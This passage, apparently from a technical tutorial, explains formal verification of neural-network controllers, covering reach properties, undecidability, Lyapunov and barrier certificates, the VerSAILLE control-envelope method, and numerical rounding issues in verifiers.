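A trajectory can also show why a system fails. Akintunde and colleagues examined one for the aircraft advisory system in which the pilot's aircraft starts about 129 feet above another and is descending at 22.5 feet per second. The network advises a climb at every step, and the pilot accelerates upward at about 8 feet per second squared, the lowest rate considered. After three seconds the aircraft are 97.7 feet apart, less than the required 100. By the paper's equations, the gap shrinks by 18.5, 10.4 and 2.4 feet in successive seconds, about 31.3 feet in total. The advice was in the right direction, but the descent didn't slow quickly enough. The same advice and acceleration would fail from any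 starting gap between 129 and about 131.3 feet.

When a box overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may be a corner that no trajectory reaches, and the box doesn't record which starting states lead there. Tools that compute sets therefore usually look for violations by simulation. When Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER, they used sampled trajectories, not the sets, to identify the four benchmark properties that fail. But sampling can easily miss a violation that occurs only from a tiny region of starting states.

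Some shapes preserve more information. In the pendulum's zonotope, the weights β₁ and β₂ specify the starting state. If the zonotope overlaps the unsafe set, a tool can pick a point in the overlap, read off these weights and simulate from that starting state. The violation may still be spurious, because the weight for the slack can take values that no true trajectory produces. Order reduction may also remove the generators that identify the starting state.

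### Reach properties and arrival times

The usual reachable-set test is stricter than the reach property it is meant to prove. The test requires all trajectories to be in the goal at the same step, while the property allows them to arrive at different times.

Suppose a vehicle starts between 1.2 and 2.3 metres from a marker and moves 0.9 metres toward it at each step. The goal is the last metre before the marker, from 0 to 1. The vehicle is between 0.3 and 1.4 at step 1, and between −0.6 and 0.5 at step 2. No step's set lies entirely inside the goal, and the sets are exact, so tighter bounds can't help. Yet the vehicle reaches the goal from every starting position, at step 1 if it starts at 1.9 or closer and at step 2 if it starts at 1.8 or further away.

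The negation of "the system is in the goal at some step" is "the system is outside the goal at every step". For a horizon of T steps and a goal set G, the query is therefore:

- x(0) is in the initial set
- x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(x(t))), for every t from 0 to T − 1
- x(t) is not in G, for every t from 1 to T

In the example, the system is outside the goal at step 1 only if it starts at 1.9 or higher, and outside it at step 2 only if it starts at 1.8 or lower. No start satisfies both conditions, so the query is UNSAT, which proves the property.

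For OVERT's car, the goal is a rectangle with the first coordinate p between −0.6 and 0.6 and the second coordinate q between −0.2 and 0.2. A mixed-integer program can express "outside" at each step with four binary variables and a large constant M:

- p ≤ −0.6 + M(1 − z₁)
- p ≥ 0.6 − M(1 − z₂)
- q ≤ −0.2 + M(1 − z₃)
- q ≥ 0.2 − M(1 − z₄)
- z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ ≥ 1

If z₁ is 1, the first line places the car to the left of the rectangle. If z₁ is 0, that line has no effect, provided M is large enough. The last line requires the car to be outside on at least one side. Over ten steps, these constraints add 40 binary variables, while the smallest controller's network adds as many as 1,000.

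A solver-based query can still require all trajectories to be in the goal at a common step. OVERT's query for goals does, because it looks for a single step at which no trajectory is outside the goal. To remove this restriction, the solver has to consider all the steps together. It also can't restart from a stored box halfway through, because the box doesn't record which trajectories have already visited the goal. The tool would have to store a box around only those that haven't.

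Tools that compute sets can also allow different arrival times. If the vehicle's initial set is split at 1.85, all vehicles that start in the nearer part are in the goal at step 1, and all that start in the further part are in it at step 2. Another option is to add a variable for the vehicle's closest approach, measured as the distance outside the goal and negative when the vehicle is inside. After two steps, the variable's largest possible value is −0.05, so every vehicle gets at least 5 centimetres inside. But the tool must encode both steps together, because separate ranges for the position and the closest approach don't capture how the two are related.

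In the CLIPPER paper, the reach property requires each starting state to have a single step at which the system is in the goal under every possible disturbance. A vehicle that arrives at step 8 with a tailwind and at step 9 without one can fail this requirement if it leaves the goal after one step. Whether the property suits an application depends on whether each starting state needs a fixed arrival time or each trajectory only needs to arrive.

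### What no method can decide

No algorithm can decide every reach property when there is no time limit. Akintunde and colleagues prove this by showing that a neural-network-controlled system can imitate any Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. The system's state holds the machine's internal state, the symbol under its head, and two real numbers that encode the tape to the left and right of the head. For example, a tape that continues 1, 0, 2 could be stored as 0.102, and a piecewise-linear update can read or replace the first digit. The system reaches its goal exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts. The proof needs only one starting state and no randomness. It still works if the controller or the environment is linear, but not if both are.

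With a time limit, the problem is decidable, and its difficulty depends on the property. In Akintunde and colleagues' model, checking an avoid property over k steps is coNP-complete, because one starting state and one sequence of the environment's choices are enough to demonstrate a violation. Their specification language also covers properties that mix "every choice" with "some choice", such as "whatever the pilot does in the first second, some later action restores a safe distance". They show that verification for the whole language is PSpace-hard, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also show that it is in coNExpTime, which means that every violation has a certificate of at most exponential length that a computer can check in time polynomial in that length.

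To refute the pilot property, a solver must find a first action after which every continuation is unsafe. The mixed-integer program therefore needs a separate copy of the later steps for each continuation, and the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An ordinary reachable set can't express the property because it merges the results of all the pilot's choices.

### Guarantees without a horizon

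A particular system can have a short proof even though the general problem is undecidable. The simplest proof uses an inductive invariant, a safe set S that the system can't leave, as described earlier. The user has to find S, then use the one-step query to check whether any state x in S has its next state g(x) outside S.

A sequence of reachable sets can sometimes prove that a system is safe forever. Suppose a tool computes each box from the one before, and the box at step 25 lies inside the box at step 10. Every state in the box at step 10 moves into the box at step 11, and so on, so from step 25 the system stays in the boxes for steps 10 to 24. If all the boxes are safe, the system is always safe. The argument may fail for tighter boxes computed directly from the initial set, because the box at step 10 can contain unreachable states that would move outside the box at step 11.

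#### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is 0 at the target state, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step, much like the energy of a machine with friction. Li and colleagues explain how to verify one with alpha-beta-CROWN. They choose a box B around the target and a level ρ, and take S to be the states in B with V(x) < ρ. The verifier must then prove, for every x in B, that

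V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

Here κ is the fraction by which V must fall at each step. The first alternative exempts states outside S. From every state in S, the system moves to another state in B with a lower V, so it stays in S and converges to the target as V shrinks toward 0.

To see what this proves, take the linear part of the pendulum's step from earlier as the whole system:

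θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1ω(t)

ω(t+1) = −0.71θ(t) + 0.6ω(t).

The function V = 7.1θ² + 4θω + ω² works, because substituting these equations shows that each step multiplies V by exactly 0.671. The pendulum therefore converges to upright. But V is as large as 11.2 in the initial set, and the states with V up to 11.2 include angles down to −1.9, so this bound alone does not prove that θ stays above −0.2167. From step 11 on, V is at most 0.14, which keeps θ at or above −0.212. A bounded check of the first ten steps, using either reachable sets or feasibility queries, would complete a proof that θ stays above −0.2167 at every step.

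Numerical verification is difficult near the target, where V barely changes. The sample code in Li and colleagues' tutorial therefore requires only V(g(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. For trajectories that stay in the box, this proves that V eventually stays at about 10⁻⁵ or less, but not that it reaches 0. For continuous-time systems, the tutorial excludes a small region around the target and proves that trajectories enter it and stay there.

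A barrier function proves that a system stays in its safe set without requiring the system to converge. The function is at least 0 on that set, and a limit on how fast it can fall keeps it from going below 0.

Engineers often train V as a second neural network together with the controller. One method repeatedly finds states where the condition fails and adds them to the training data. Li and colleagues say this method typically needs specially designed initial weights and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They prefer certified training, which some of them helped develop. It uses the verifier's bounds directly as a training objective, and for a two-dimensional quadrotor it produced a model that was five times faster to verify.

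A failed query of this kind doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. The solver has found a state where V doesn't fall fast enough or the next state leaves the box, but the system may never visit that state, and a different V might work.

#### Control envelopes

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, which reuses safety proofs from control theory. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state without choosing among them. Someone must first prove that the system stays safe as long as it obeys the envelope. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that interact with continuous motion.

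Suppose a car is closing on the one in front at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes a new decision every second. It needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed. If the gap is 50 metres, holding its speed for another second would leave 40, so the envelope allows it. If the gap is 15 metres, holding speed would leave only 5, so the car must brake now. The invariant is that the gap always exceeds the braking distance.

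VerSAILLE then uses a network verifier to check whether the network ever chooses a forbidden action in a state that satisfies the invariant. If the answer is UNSAT, the safety proof also applies to the network, with no time limit. The query contains one copy of the network and no equations of motion, because the envelope's proof already covers the motion.

The braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore use OVERT to enclose the nonlinear conditions in linear pieces. To rule out spurious counterexamples, they take the region around each counterexample where no unit switches on or off. The network is linear in that region, so an exact solver can check the original condition using only the network's few inputs as variables.

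They tested the method on eight networks for the vertical collision-avoidance system, each with 270 ReLUs, using an envelope that earlier work had proved safe. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level and ignored the "clear of conflict" advisory. Two networks passed, in about 20 minutes each, and one of these proofs needed the exact check. The other six failed. For each of those, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list every region of unsafe advice, and it found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network. In one example, a network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft come too close six seconds later. When the other aircraft was allowed to climb or descend, the two networks that had passed also had counterexamples.

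A query-based method can also produce sets, but they contain states where the network gives unsafe advice rather than reachable states. Engineers can use these sets to retrain the network or to decide when a fallback controller should take over.

The main requirement is a proven envelope. For a new machine, someone must write and prove one or generate it automatically. An envelope that is stricter than necessary may reject a safe network.

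### Numerical errors

Most of these proofs treat values as real numbers, but computers round them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A deployed network can therefore produce slightly different outputs from the network the verifier analysed if it adds its weighted inputs in a different order.

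Solvers also allow small violations of their constraints. Akintunde and colleagues used the Gurobi solver's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and relied on Gurobi to handle other numerical issues. Their aircraft trajectory ends with a gap of 97.719 feet, but the paper's equations give 97.725 feet even from the smallest permitted starting gap. They don't explain the difference, though tolerances could produce an error of this size. For example, the constraint y ≤ u·z should keep a ReLU's output y at 0 when the unit is off (z = 0). If u is 6,000 and the solver accepts z = 0.000001 as 0, y can reach 0.006.

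A tolerance like this mostly adds solutions, so it tends to cause false SAT answers, which a replay can expose. False UNSAT answers are more dangerous, and can occur when rounding excludes a real trajectory. OVERT reduces this risk by adding margins to its bounds on the dynamics and by building its boxes from the solver's proven bounds, called dual bounds. But the solver computes the dual bounds in floating-point arithmetic too, so some risk remains. A query returns no bound that the user could widen to allow for rounding, but the user can tighten the limit slightly, for example by checking whether θ can fall to −0.2157 instead of −0.2167.

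Sets are easier to test for errors than UNSAT answers. If even one simulated state falls outside its set by more than rounding in the simulation could explain, it reveals an error like the one in NNV's late pendulum sets. A second program can also check whether each one-step set contains every successor of the states in the previous set. An UNSAT answer comes with no intermediate results to check unless the solver also writes out a proof.

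*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly contest for network verifiers in which a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Some counterexample files lacked the network's output or gave a value different from the one that the standard software onnxruntime computed, so the organisers discarded the reported outputs and ran the inputs through onnxruntime themselves.

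This procedure checks claimed violations better than claimed proofs. The correct answer is generally not known in advance, so a false proof is caught and penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tools also treat rounding differently. PyRAT's developers say its bounds remain valid despite rounding (floating-point soundness), while alpha-beta-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

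Guarantees with no time limit depend on the same software. VerSAILLE's envelope proof is symbolic, but its check of the network uses nnenum, another entrant in the contest, which relies on a numerical linear-program solver. A rounding error in that check could invalidate the guarantee for all future steps.
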